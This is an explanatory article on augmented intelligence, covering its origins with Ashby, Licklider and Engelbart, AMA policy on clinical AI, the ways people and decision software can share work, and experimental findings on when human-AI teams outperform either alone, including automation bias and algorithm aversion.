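# Augmented intelligence: how people and automatic decision systems decide together, and who needs to understand the system

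## What is augmented intelligence?

Augmented intelligence is the use of machines to extend human thinking and decisions, with a person still taking part in the decision. For example, a doctor may read a scan with software that marks suspicious areas, or a loan officer may see a computed risk score before answering an applicant. In automation, by contrast, the machine does the work without the person. A psychiatrist, a psychologist and an engineer worked out the idea of augmented intelligence between 1956 and 1962, when most people who used a computer handed in punched cards and waited hours for the result. Two practical questions today are whether a person and a machine together decide better than either would alone, and how much each of the people involved has to understand about the machine.

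### The idea from 1956 to 1962

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) asked whether machines might amplify people's intellectual power, as engines had amplified their physical power for more than a century. He treated intelligence as a power of selection. Solving a problem means picking the right item from a set of possible ones, such as the right number for a sum or the right move in a game. A machine that amplifies selection would therefore amplify intelligence.

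One of Ashby's examples from the same year has twenty men who must keep two thousand rooms at a steady temperature and humidity. They cannot do it by turning the controls themselves, but twenty may be enough if they become mechanics and look after air-conditioners instead. The extra control comes partly from the machines' designers and partly from the rooms, because each air-conditioner responds to the temperature around it without a mechanic having to read it. The mechanics therefore no longer know how warm a given room is. Much of the difficulty in supervising decision software arises in the same way, because the software helps by processing more information than its supervisor can, which also makes its decisions hard for the supervisor to check.

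The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was more definite about who should do what. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), reprinted in Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990), he assigned people the goals, hypotheses, criteria and evaluation of results, and computers the routine work that prepares the way for a decision. He had some evidence for this split from tracking his own working hours in 1957, when he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. An example of this routine work was comparing six sets of results on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that his record of his own work was thin evidence for how scientists in general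 spend their time.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines might in time outdo the brain at most of what it does. Until then, he thought people and computers would work together for perhaps fifteen years, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, gave the idea its best-known definition. He meant by the phrase "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it as far as his purposes require, and to find solutions. He was specific about what would count as an increase:

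- understanding a situation faster, or understanding it better;
- gaining a useful grasp of a situation that used to be too complex;
- reaching solutions faster, or reaching better ones;
- solving problems that had seemed insoluble.

Only some of these involve being right more often. By this definition, a tool that lets a lawyer reach the same conclusion in half the time augments her.

Engelbart's example is an architect who designs a building at a screen about three feet on a side, with the help of a computer called the "clerk". The architect cuts an excavation into a hillside, adds walls, and moves the whole structure five feet. The clerk redraws the view, looks up catalogue data, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about the glare.

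In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) listed four classes of help: physical tools, language (the concepts and symbols a person thinks with), methods of working, and training. The computer was a new item in only the first class. Engelbart treated a trained person together with tools, language and methods as a single system, and argued that the best way to improve the system is to study it as a whole. He imagined a typewriter that could copy passages out of old drafts, roughly as a word processor does now. Besides typing faster, its owner would start to write differently, putting down thoughts in any order and rearranging them afterwards. If the same holds for decision software, testing the software by itself doesn't show how well a doctor will decide with it.

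### What the term means now

IEEE's *Augmented Intelligence*, an overview from the international engineering association, reserves the term for systems in which a human makes the final decision. Engelbart's earlier criterion was whether the person had become more capable. A system can meet the IEEE definition even if it makes the person's judgement worse.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians in the United States, writes "augmented intelligence" where most people write "artificial intelligence", and also shortens it to "AI". The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* uses the term for artificial intelligence in its assistive role, designed to enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. The AMA has preferred the term since its first policy on the subject. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’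 in new policy* quotes the association's explanation that the term reflects "the enhanced capabilities of human clinical decision-making".

In the AMA's 2026 survey, more than 80 per cent of physicians reported using AI in their professional work, double the rate of 2023. The figure covers professional use of any kind, so it does not measure how many physicians use AI to help diagnose patients.

At their 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association's delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist and not make decisions autonomously, the AMA announced. The delegates also planned for software that acts by itself. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* lists the conditions they want in law for autonomous and semiautonomous tools, among them that the treating physician directs their use and that auditable data demonstrate their safety.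 Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes AMA guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks themselves. The central principle of that guidance is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence". The AMA's preferred term, augmented intelligence, therefore expresses an aim for the whole field and is a poor guide to how any particular product works.

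### A decision system and the people around it

An automatic decision system is software that produces a decision, or a score or recommendation on which a decision is based. Laws have their own definitions. Most such systems are built around a model, a calculation that turns facts about a case into an output. In machine learning, a computer fits that calculation to records of past cases, so no programmer writes out the rules. According to IEEE, the system usually also includes a threshold or ranking, a layer that provides explanations, and a workflow that tracks when people override the output.

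Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. A model uses her income, debts and repayment history to estimate a 12 per cent chance that she will fail to repay. The bank's threshold is 10 per cent, so the software recommends refusal. A loan officer then reads the file and decides whether to approve the loan.

The engineers, including data scientists, are the people who built, tested or maintain the model. The loan officer is the decision-maker, who sees the model's output and has the final say. The applicant is the affected person, the one the decision is about. A lay user is someone who uses a system's output without training in machine learning or in the field of the decision. For example, the bank might run the same model on a public web page that tells visitors whether they are likely to get a loan. A visitor who relies on that page is a lay user, and may later become an applicant. The loan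 officer is not a lay user because she knows lending, though she may understand the model no better than the applicant does.

These people have different questions about the same 12 per cent. The engineer wants to know whether the model is right about applicants in general, and what patterns it relies on. The officer has to judge whether to believe the figure for one particular applicant. The visitor to the web page wonders what "likely" means. The applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down and what she could change.

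### Four ways to divide the work

The officer in this example receives advice, but a bank could set this up in other ways. The clearest difference between these arrangements is what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | No decision follows | Software warns a doctor that two drugs may interact, and the doctor chooses what to prescribe |
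| The machine decides and a person may veto | The machine's decision takes effect | A phone replaces a misspelt word unless the writer rejects the change |
| Machine and person each take some of the cases | The machine's cases go through and the person's cases wait | An automatic passport gate admits most travellers and sends the rest to an officer |
| The machine decides alone | The machine's decision takes effect | A car's control unit fires the airbag in a crash |

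Giving a loan officer a veto instead of advice changes what happens when the officer is too overworked to read a file. If the system only advises, the applicant waits for the officer to decide. With a veto, the system's decision stands unless the officer overrides it, so an applicant can be refused without the officer reading her file.

Medicine has a more finely graded scheme. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, belongs to the code set for medical procedures and services in the United States, and it sorts software by its output. Assistive software brings out relevant data without computing a score or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software computes something new, such as a risk score, and leaves the interpretation to others. Autonomous software interprets the case itself, at one of three levels:

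- At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician must implement or reject.
- At Level II it will act on its own recommendation, after allowing a reasonable opportunity to stop it.
- At Level III it starts the treatment or other action itself and continues unless a physician steps in.

In the table's terms, Level I is advice, despite its name, and Level II is a decision with a veto. Level III falls between a veto and a machine that decides alone, because the physician typically reviews progress over several interventions instead of approving each one beforehand. In the appendix, "augmentative" describes a type of output, a much narrower meaning than "augmented" has in the rest of the AMA's writing.

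Licklider had already proposed a rule for splitting cases, in which people handle very unlikely situations and fill in wherever the computer has no routine that applies. He pointed out that such situations, taken together, are often far too common to ignore. If a thousand different oddities each occur once in 100,000 cases, and never together, they make up one case in a hundred. The rule's weakness is that someone or something must first recognise the odd case. In the passport hall the gate does this, so the officer never sees a traveller whom the gate has wrongly let through.

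### Automation under another name

A company can call almost any of these arrangements augmented intelligence as long as a person is involved somewhere, and critics can fairly object that the term is then just a label for ordinary automation. Licklider recognized this problem in 1960 in large control systems whose designers had wanted full automation but fallen short, leaving human operators to do mainly what had proved infeasible to automate. These operators were there "more to help than to be helped". Licklider borrowed the name "humanly extended machines" for such systems and did not consider them partnerships.

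A workable test is whether the person had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. If the bank sends the loan officer 240 files in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each, which is enough to read a score but hardly enough to question it. If she sees only the score, she has no grounds for disagreeing. If every approval against the software's recommendation needs a manager's signature and counts against her at the end of the year, she will learn to follow the recommendation. Any one of these conditions is enough to make her final say mostly a formality.

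A doctor who expects to be sued for ignoring an AI tool's recommendation has little practical freedom to ignore it. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that delegates of the American Medical Association voted to seek laws that would shield physicians from liability when they decline to follow such a recommendation.

Health insurance is an example of the information problem. Insurers increasingly use software to deny or cut payment for care, and the AMA already had a policy that a physician must make the final decision. In 2026, Henry reports, its delegates also asked that insurers be required to give the physician and the patient the clinical logic, evidence and version history of any tool behind a refusal. The delegates seem to have concluded that having a physician make the final decision was not enough.

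The number of overrides doesn't show whether an arrangement passes the test for augmentation. An officer who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 may have no real choice, or she may have a good model and the sense to use it. Finding out which requires looking at her working conditions. The result applies to the workplace rather than the product, since the same software can be augmentation at one bank and automation at another. An arrangement that fails the test isn't necessarily a bad one, since nobody wants a veto over an airbag, for example. Experiments are needed to show whether decisions improve when a person could decide otherwise.

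### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Managers can grant time and authority by changing the rules of the job, but information is harder to supply because it depends on how the model works. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (AMA, 2025) describes how the AMA's delegates addressed this problem at their June 2025 annual meeting. Under the policy the AMA announced, a clinical tool is explainable if it explains its outputs in a way that physicians and other qualified people can access, interpret and act on when they decide about care. The policy calls for an independent third party, such as a regulator or a medical society, to judge whether a tool qualifies, so that nobody has to rely on the developer's claim. Developers keep some protection for their intellectual property, but the need for an explanation takes priority.

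The report behind the policy gave a reason close to the test above. Without an explanation, a clinician may feel compelled to act on a result even though she doesn't know where it came from and can't assess it. The AMA also said that explanations are no substitute for other ways of establishing that a tool is safe and effective, such as randomized trials.

A model's output can be explained in two ways. An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. A bank might give an applicant 20 points for five years in the same job, subtract 15 for a missed payment, apply a few similar rules, and lend to anyone who reaches 50. The loan officer can explain the decision by redoing the sum on paper. Other models combine hundreds of inputs in a calculation too long for anyone to follow. For these, engineers can use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation, an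 account of the output made afterwards, for example that existing debt counted most heavily against the applicant. Such an account may be easy to read but wrong about what the model did. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model computed. The points table does not have this problem because its calculation is the explanation, although the table may still be a bad way to choose borrowers.

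Either sort of explanation could satisfy the AMA's definition, which depends on what a physician can do with the explanation. A regulator who also wanted to know whether a post hoc explanation accurately described the model would have to test that separately.

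## When do a person and a machine decide better together than either does alone?

Suppose a bank's loan officers judge 70 per cent of applicants correctly by themselves, its software judges 80 per cent correctly, and officers who see the software's score judge 76 per cent correctly. The software has improved the officers' decisions, but the bank would make fewer mistakes if the software decided alone. Researchers call it human augmentation when a person with a machine does better than the person alone. They call it synergy, or complementarity, only when the pair does better than either alone.

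If the law requires a person to decide, human augmentation is reason enough to use the software. If the bank may automate the decision, accuracy is a reason to keep the officer involved only if there is synergy, though the bank may have other reasons, such as wanting someone to answer for the outcome.

### What experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results in total. The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 medium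 and 0.8 large.

| Person and AI together, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, there was human augmentation without synergy. But almost all the variation in the synergy results (about 98 per cent) came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, and by far the clearest of those differences was which partner was stronger. The pair tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

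In more than 95 per cent of these systems, the AI advised and the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging which cases they should decide for themselves. That would explain the pattern, but the pooled data can't confirm it.

The type of task also mattered. Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Decisions about loans and diagnoses are choices among fixed options, the kind of task that showed a loss.

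These experiments are limited as evidence about work today because they predate current models, and many took place on researchers' own platforms with students or paid online workers. By design, they also exclude any task that the person or the machine couldn't do at all alone. They therefore can't show whether people and machines together can solve problems that once seemed insoluble, which Engelbart counted as a form of augmentation.

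### Hotel reviews, birds and satellite images

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested people on three different tasks with an AI that was equally accurate on each. Each of the 225 online workers labelled 30 items. The "AI" was a set of scripted answers, 22 of them right (73 per cent), though the researchers told participants it was 90 per cent accurate. Seven of its eight errors fell among ten items of two difficult kinds. Some participants worked without the AI, some saw its answers, and some also saw a note on each difficult item giving the AI's accuracy on similar items.

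| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Naming birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People working alone were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews. With the AI's help they did much better, but still worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people working alone did better than the AI, and people working with the AI did better than either alone.

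The synergy on birds appeared in the group that saw the notes. For example, the AI was wrong about four in five of the woodpecker pictures. People working alone could tell the two woodpecker species apart, people who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse, and people who also saw the notes did well. So the participants knew enough to correct the AI, but needed to be told where to do so.

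The notes didn't help in the same way with the reviews. Participants read that the AI was poor on very short reviews and on reviews with more than three exclamation marks, yet accuracy on those reviews didn't change. Cabrera and colleagues think that people who knew an answer was doubtful still didn't know what to do about it. A review is either fake or genuine, so in the group where the AI was right only one time in five, participants could have been right four times in five by reversing all its answers, but apparently few did.

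The third task suggests that synergy takes more than a person who is better than the AI. People alone labelled about 90 per cent of satellite images correctly, far above the AI's 73 per cent, and adding the AI made no significant difference. However, with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small gain.

### Counting corrections and rejections

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider a doctor who writes down a judgement, sees the software's answer, and then gives a final answer. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. Counting how often each pattern occurs helps show where the team gains or loses.

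Compare the final answers with the software's. Wherever both are right or both are wrong, the case makes no difference to the comparison. What remains is a subtraction, and the same reasoning works for the doctor's first answers:

- The team's gain over the software is the number of software errors it corrects, minus the number of right software answers it rejects.
- The team's gain over the doctor is the number of the doctor's first errors it corrects, minus the number of right first answers it abandons.

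Synergy means that both numbers are positive.

The conditions become simpler if the doctor never abandons an answer that the software shares, because then only disagreements count. Campagner and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, synergy occurs if and only if the doctor is right more often than wrong when she overrules the software, and the software is right more often than wrong when she gives way to it. If the software is more accurate overall, the first condition is enough, because a team that beats the stronger partner also beats the weaker one.

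An organisation with good software can therefore check whether more than half of the decisions to overrule it turn out to be right. A hospital can often find this out from later tests, but a bank can do so only partly because it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven sets of clinical data and found synergy in three. The doctors were slightly more accurate than the software in those three, and the software was more accurate in the other four. The pooled experiments showed the same split. The published counts are detailed enough to work through one study with synergy and one without.

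| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Doctor's first answer right | 76% | 77% |
| Software right | 80% | 73% |
| Final answer right | 77% | 80% |
| Software wrong, final answer right | 203 | 1,199 |
| Software right, final answer wrong | 249 | 424 |
| Gain over the software | −46 | +775 |
| First answer wrong, final answer right | 47 | 1,072 |
| First answer right, final answer wrong | 32 | 713 |
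| Gain over the doctor | +15 | +359 |

The radiologists' final answers on knee scans scored one percentage point higher than their first answers but three points lower than the software, which is human augmentation without synergy. The endoscopists' final answers scored about three points higher than their first answers and seven points higher than the software.

Some of the corrections in the table have nothing to do with advice. In 245 of the colorectal cases, the doctor and the software were both wrong at first and the doctor finished right, perhaps after a second look at the video. In another 173, both were right at first and the doctor finished wrong. The endoscopists would still have gained on both comparisons if these cases were left out. A more serious problem is that these sums treat a missed lesion and a false alarm as equally bad, which hospitals would not do.

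### Did strong software make the doctors passive?

Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which the software's strong advantage erodes the doctors' habit of correcting it. If so, the doctors should have accepted a lot of wrong advice, but the researchers' own counts suggest they didn't.

In the knee study, the radiologist's first answer differed from the software's 507 times. The software was right in 284 of those cases, but the radiologists accepted its advice in only 46 of them and rejected it in 238. It was wrong in the other 223, where they accepted its advice 21 times and rejected it 202 times. Nearly all the damage came from under-reliance, the rejection of right advice. The other three failures show the same pattern. In a study of heart traces, doctors rejected right advice 102 times and accepted wrong advice 12 times. The corresponding figures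 were 649 and 75 in one endoscopy study, and 350 and 61 in another.

The endoscopists who achieved synergy deferred to the software more often than the knee radiologists did. When the software disagreed with them and was right, they followed it 77 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the radiologists. They also followed it 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 9 per cent, but still did better overall because they took so much more of the good advice. A hospital that responded to the knee results by warning its radiologists against trusting software would probably have made things worse.

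The comparison is loose because the specialties differ, and the knee study used simulated software while the colorectal study used a real tool. All seven studies also asked for the doctor's own answer first. People who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, and doctors who see the software's answer before forming a view might defer much more. The trap may well exist in other workplaces, but it doesn't describe these four studies well.

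### Broken legs

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described what a person can add to a statistical formula that usually predicts better than they do. In the usual telling of his example, a formula gives a very high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The broken leg is decisive, but too rare for a formula built on past evenings to include.

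But people also see exceptions where there are none. The knee radiologists kept their own answer over the software's 440 times. The software was wrong in 202 of those cases and right in the other 238. The radiologists missed few of the software's errors, but they lost accuracy because they overruled it too often when it was right.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that no simple rule based on confidence can safely settle disagreements between a person and a machine without someone having to recognise the exceptions. Such a rule might follow whichever partner is surer, or average how sure they are. The result holds even when both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which either gives an 80 per cent chance, 80 per cent do happen.

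A small invented example shows how this can go wrong. An officer and a model each estimate the chance that 20 applicants will repay.

| Applicants | Officer's estimate | Model's estimate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | All repay |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | None repay |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | None repay |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Both repay |

Both are calibrated. The officer gives 15 people an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and 12 of them repay. She gives another five a 40 per cent chance, and two repay. The model's totals are the same. If each lends to anyone above 50 per cent, each is right about 15 of the 20 applicants. If they average their estimates, the six people they disagree about come out at 60 per cent, so the bank lends to all six, and none repays. Together they are right about only 12 applicants, fewer than either alone. Following whichever estimate is more confident produces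 the same six mistakes.

The theorem generalises this to any fixed rule that turns the partners' probabilities into a yes or a no. Unless the rule always follows the same partner, it does worse than the least accurate partner on some set of cases. The one exception is when a calibrated partner gives a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, because it is then always right and the other can safely give way. Being 95 per cent sure isn't enough, because the 5 per cent of mistakes might fall exactly where the other partner disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore see one guaranteed form of teamwork, in which one partner decides and the other steps in only to catch obvious errors, as with automatic line calls in tennis.

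The theorem shows that each such rule fails in some cases, but not how often this happens in real workplaces. It also covers only rules that use the two probabilities and nothing else, whereas a doctor can look at the scan and may notice something that explains the disagreement. The theorem does mean that good calibration alone doesn't guarantee that two partners will decide better together than either would alone.

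Peng and colleagues identify two things that successful combinations elsewhere have relied on. One is that the partners make independent mistakes. A majority of jurors is more reliable than a single juror if each is right more often than not and they don't tend to make the same mistakes, but we can't assume that a doctor and a model make independent mistakes. The other is learning from experience how the partners behave in combination. In the example, a bank that kept records would notice that applicants on whom the officer and the model disagree never repay. It could refuse them all and be right about 18 applicants out of 20.

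### An experiment in which the team won

The pooled results stop in mid-2023, and a more recent experiment gave a better result. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants in a classroom experiment play a game of managing one product's stock. In each period, players decided how much to order without knowing the coming demand or exactly when deliveries would arrive. Unsold stock and shortages both cost money. The three versions of the game used real sales data.

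All the players had help from a conventional ordering formula. In one arrangement, they saw only its recommendation. In another, they also saw the recommendation and reasoning of a language model that was given the formula's output. In a third, the language model placed the orders, and players could send it written guidance every four periods. The researchers also ran the formula and the language model without people.

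| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model with formula, person gives occasional guidance | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by formula | 0.466 |
| Language model with formula, no person | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by language model and formula | 0.534 |

The last arrangement beat the better of the person alone and the language model alone by about 10 per cent. The language model alone was slightly better than the person alone, so this result is also an exception to the pattern in the older experiments. Players who decided each order themselves did much better than players who gave general guidance to a machine that decided, although stronger models or a better way of passing on guidance could change that.

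Some of what the players contributed closely resembled Meehl's example. In one version of the game, some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting them as stock in transit, so it ordered too little. The language model detected the missing orders only some of the time, and when it didn't, players raised the order. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and, when the product was a blazer, adjusted for the season.

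The "person alone" in this comparison had a formula to help, so the figure does not apply to unaided judgement. The average can also rise without any individual gaining, if weak players copy the machine and strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues tested for this and found a clear average benefit to individuals in only one of the three games, but they calculate that at least 30 to 60 per cent of players, depending on the game, did better with the machine than either they or the machine would have done alone.

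### Splitting the cases instead

In all these arrangements the person looks at every case, or at least every order. The alternative is to split the cases between machine and person, as at the automatic passport gate. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three older experiments with a similar arrangement, in which the person and the machine were each assigned parts of the task in advance. The average gain was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

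Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the idea on fact-checking. In July 2024 they asked 1,501 Americans to each judge 30 statements as true or false. Participants could open a web search with one click, and they also saw a calibrated estimate, based on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, of the probability that the statement was true. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 73.3 per cent they would have scored by copying the AI.

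That near-tie combines two opposite effects. When the AI's estimate was 50 per cent, and therefore useless, participants were right 62 per cent of the time. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had agreed with it. So the researchers worked out a division in which the AI judges every statement with an estimate below 33 or above 69 per cent and people judge the rest. In September 2024 they tested this and other arrangements on new participants.

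| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI judges everything | 73.3% |
| AI takes the confident cases, people judge the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI takes the confident cases, people judge the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the participants and the AI produced modest synergy, whereas giving participants advice on every case produced none. Once the cases were divided, advice added 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal statistical rule using both the AI's estimates and the participants' reported estimates would reach 75.3 per cent, so a better way of combining the two would have added little.

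Radiologists seem to be a similar case. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* quotes the summary of a paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz. The radiologists in that study gave the AI's information too little weight and did not account for its overlap with what they already knew. The paper concludes that unless those mistakes can be corrected, the best system gives each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. The blog's author is more hopeful about collaboration in general and is "pretty sure" that he and Google's AI do better together than either does alone, but he offers no measurements.

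Splitting decisions between people and the system has a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show. In the fact-checking system, a statement with an estimated 70 per cent chance of being true counts as true, and no person looks at it. About three in ten such statements are false. Splitting is still more accurate, because people would have made even more mistakes on those statements, but nobody gets the chance to notice a decisive fact that the system missed, like the broken leg. Licklider's rule for dividing work had the same weakness.

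Computer scientists have tried to improve the division of cases between person and machine with a method called learning to defer. The system learns to hand over the cases in which this particular person is likely to do better than it would. A simpler system hands over any case it is unsure about, even a blurred scan that the radiologist can't read either. Learning to defer requires records of how the person and the system each did on the same cases, and Peng and colleagues argue that no method can guarantee success without them. Collecting these records means having people decide many cases that the machine could have handled, and presumably starting again when the model or the staff change.

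### What stronger models leave for the person

The counting rule suggests that a person's help becomes harmful as the machine improves, even if the person is as good as ever. For example, suppose a reviewer spots 90 per cent of the machine's errors and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of its right answers. If the machine is right 80 times in 100, she corrects 18 errors and spoils 4 right answers, a net gain of 14. If it is right 98 times in 100, she corrects about 2 errors and spoils about 5 right answers, a net loss of about 3. Her gains and losses cancel out when the machine is right about 95 per cent of the time. Above that level, she has to overrule it less readily or review only selected cases to be of help.

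In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In his 2010 essay "The Chess Master and the Computer", Kasparov described a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs using three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their victory to a better way of working with the machines.

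The 2005 result was good evidence at the time that a person with a computer beats a computer alone. People often cite it as proof, but chess programs have become far stronger since. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly all games between the strongest players now end in draws, so it's hard to tell from the results whether the person still contributes anything.

In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of the same change on fact-checking by calculating what would happen if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best division of the work would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than before. The combined system would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. This is a projection from how the 2024 participants behaved, and nobody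 has yet run the experiment. The task also suits the machine, because the statements come from Wikipedia and checking them requires no local knowledge, such as knowing that a delivery has gone missing.

Even a very accurate machine can leave a person something to correct if the two make different mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared the errors of people and language models in forecasting and social science and found them positively correlated, meaning that the two tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

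Byun and Wilder's theory explains why overlap between the AI's errors and a decision-maker's own matters when she doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. If its errors are unrelated or opposite to hers, she can always gain by giving it a little weight, provided she knows it has at least some connection with the truth. If the errors overlap, she can count on a gain only when the overlap is below a limit. That limit is the weakest connection with the truth that the AI might have, multiplied by the share of her own judgement that is noise. The limit shrinks as her judgement improves, so people with poor judgement can most safely use an AI that shares their errors. Byun and Wilder regard this as a step towards automation and away from complementarity.

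They also instructed the language models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed, which noticeably reduced the overlap but didn't consistently remove it. They propose that developers train and evaluate models partly on whether they supply what people lack, whereas most tests measure only whether a model is right.

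## What helps people judge when to follow the machine?

The endoscopists who achieved synergy followed their software's right advice much more often than its wrong advice. To do better, a hospital would have to widen that gap. Warning doctors to be sceptical may make them follow both kinds of advice less often, and reminding them how accurate the software is may make them follow both more often, so neither necessarily improves their decisions.

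### Why people misjudge advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of the effect from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

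| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the machine's advice was wrong. Hospitals would presumably not keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the figures show how radiologists respond to wrong advice, not how often it would harm patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of heart traces. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the machine's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and in a tenth of the misdiagnosed cases the patient received unnecessary drugs.

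Anchoring happens when a first answer pulls later judgements towards it. That answer can be the machine's, if the person sees it first, or the person's own. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed about a fifth of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case correctly, but the cardiologists' error rate improved only slightly with its help. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming, and they kept making those errors even when the AI showed them the right diagnosis. They did become faster and more consistent, which Engelbart would have counted as augmentation.

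Cardiologists also say that an AI does not easily change their minds. In a survey by Mahdavi (2026), they wanted to be 65 to 69 per cent confident in their own first diagnosis before disregarding an AI that contradicted it. When they disagreed with the AI, they tended to order more tests or seek a second opinion instead of deferring to it.

People may also turn against a machine after they see it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting model perform were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. This aversion depends on finding out about the mistake, and a radiologist may learn only months later that the software missed a tumour.

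Accurate software also gives people little practice in catching its errors. A doctor who sees 20 results each working day from software that is wrong 1% of the time sees about one error a week, and may never learn which result was wrong. After a few months, she has plenty of evidence that the software is reliable but almost none about what its errors look like.

### Can people spot a bad reason?

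Explanations might help, because a person who sees the reasons for a recommendation may notice when they are bad. Suppose the bank's software recommends refusing an applicant mainly because of a missed payment, and explains this to a loan officer who knows that the bank mislaid that payment. She then has grounds to object to the recommendation.

Explanations made no difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Some earlier studies had looked more encouraging, but in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a flaw in that evidence. When an AI is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often, even a worthless explanation, will raise their accuracy. In one study, people detected deceptive reviews with 51 per cent accuracy on their own and 75 per cent with an AI that provided explanations,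 but the AI alone reached 87 per cent.

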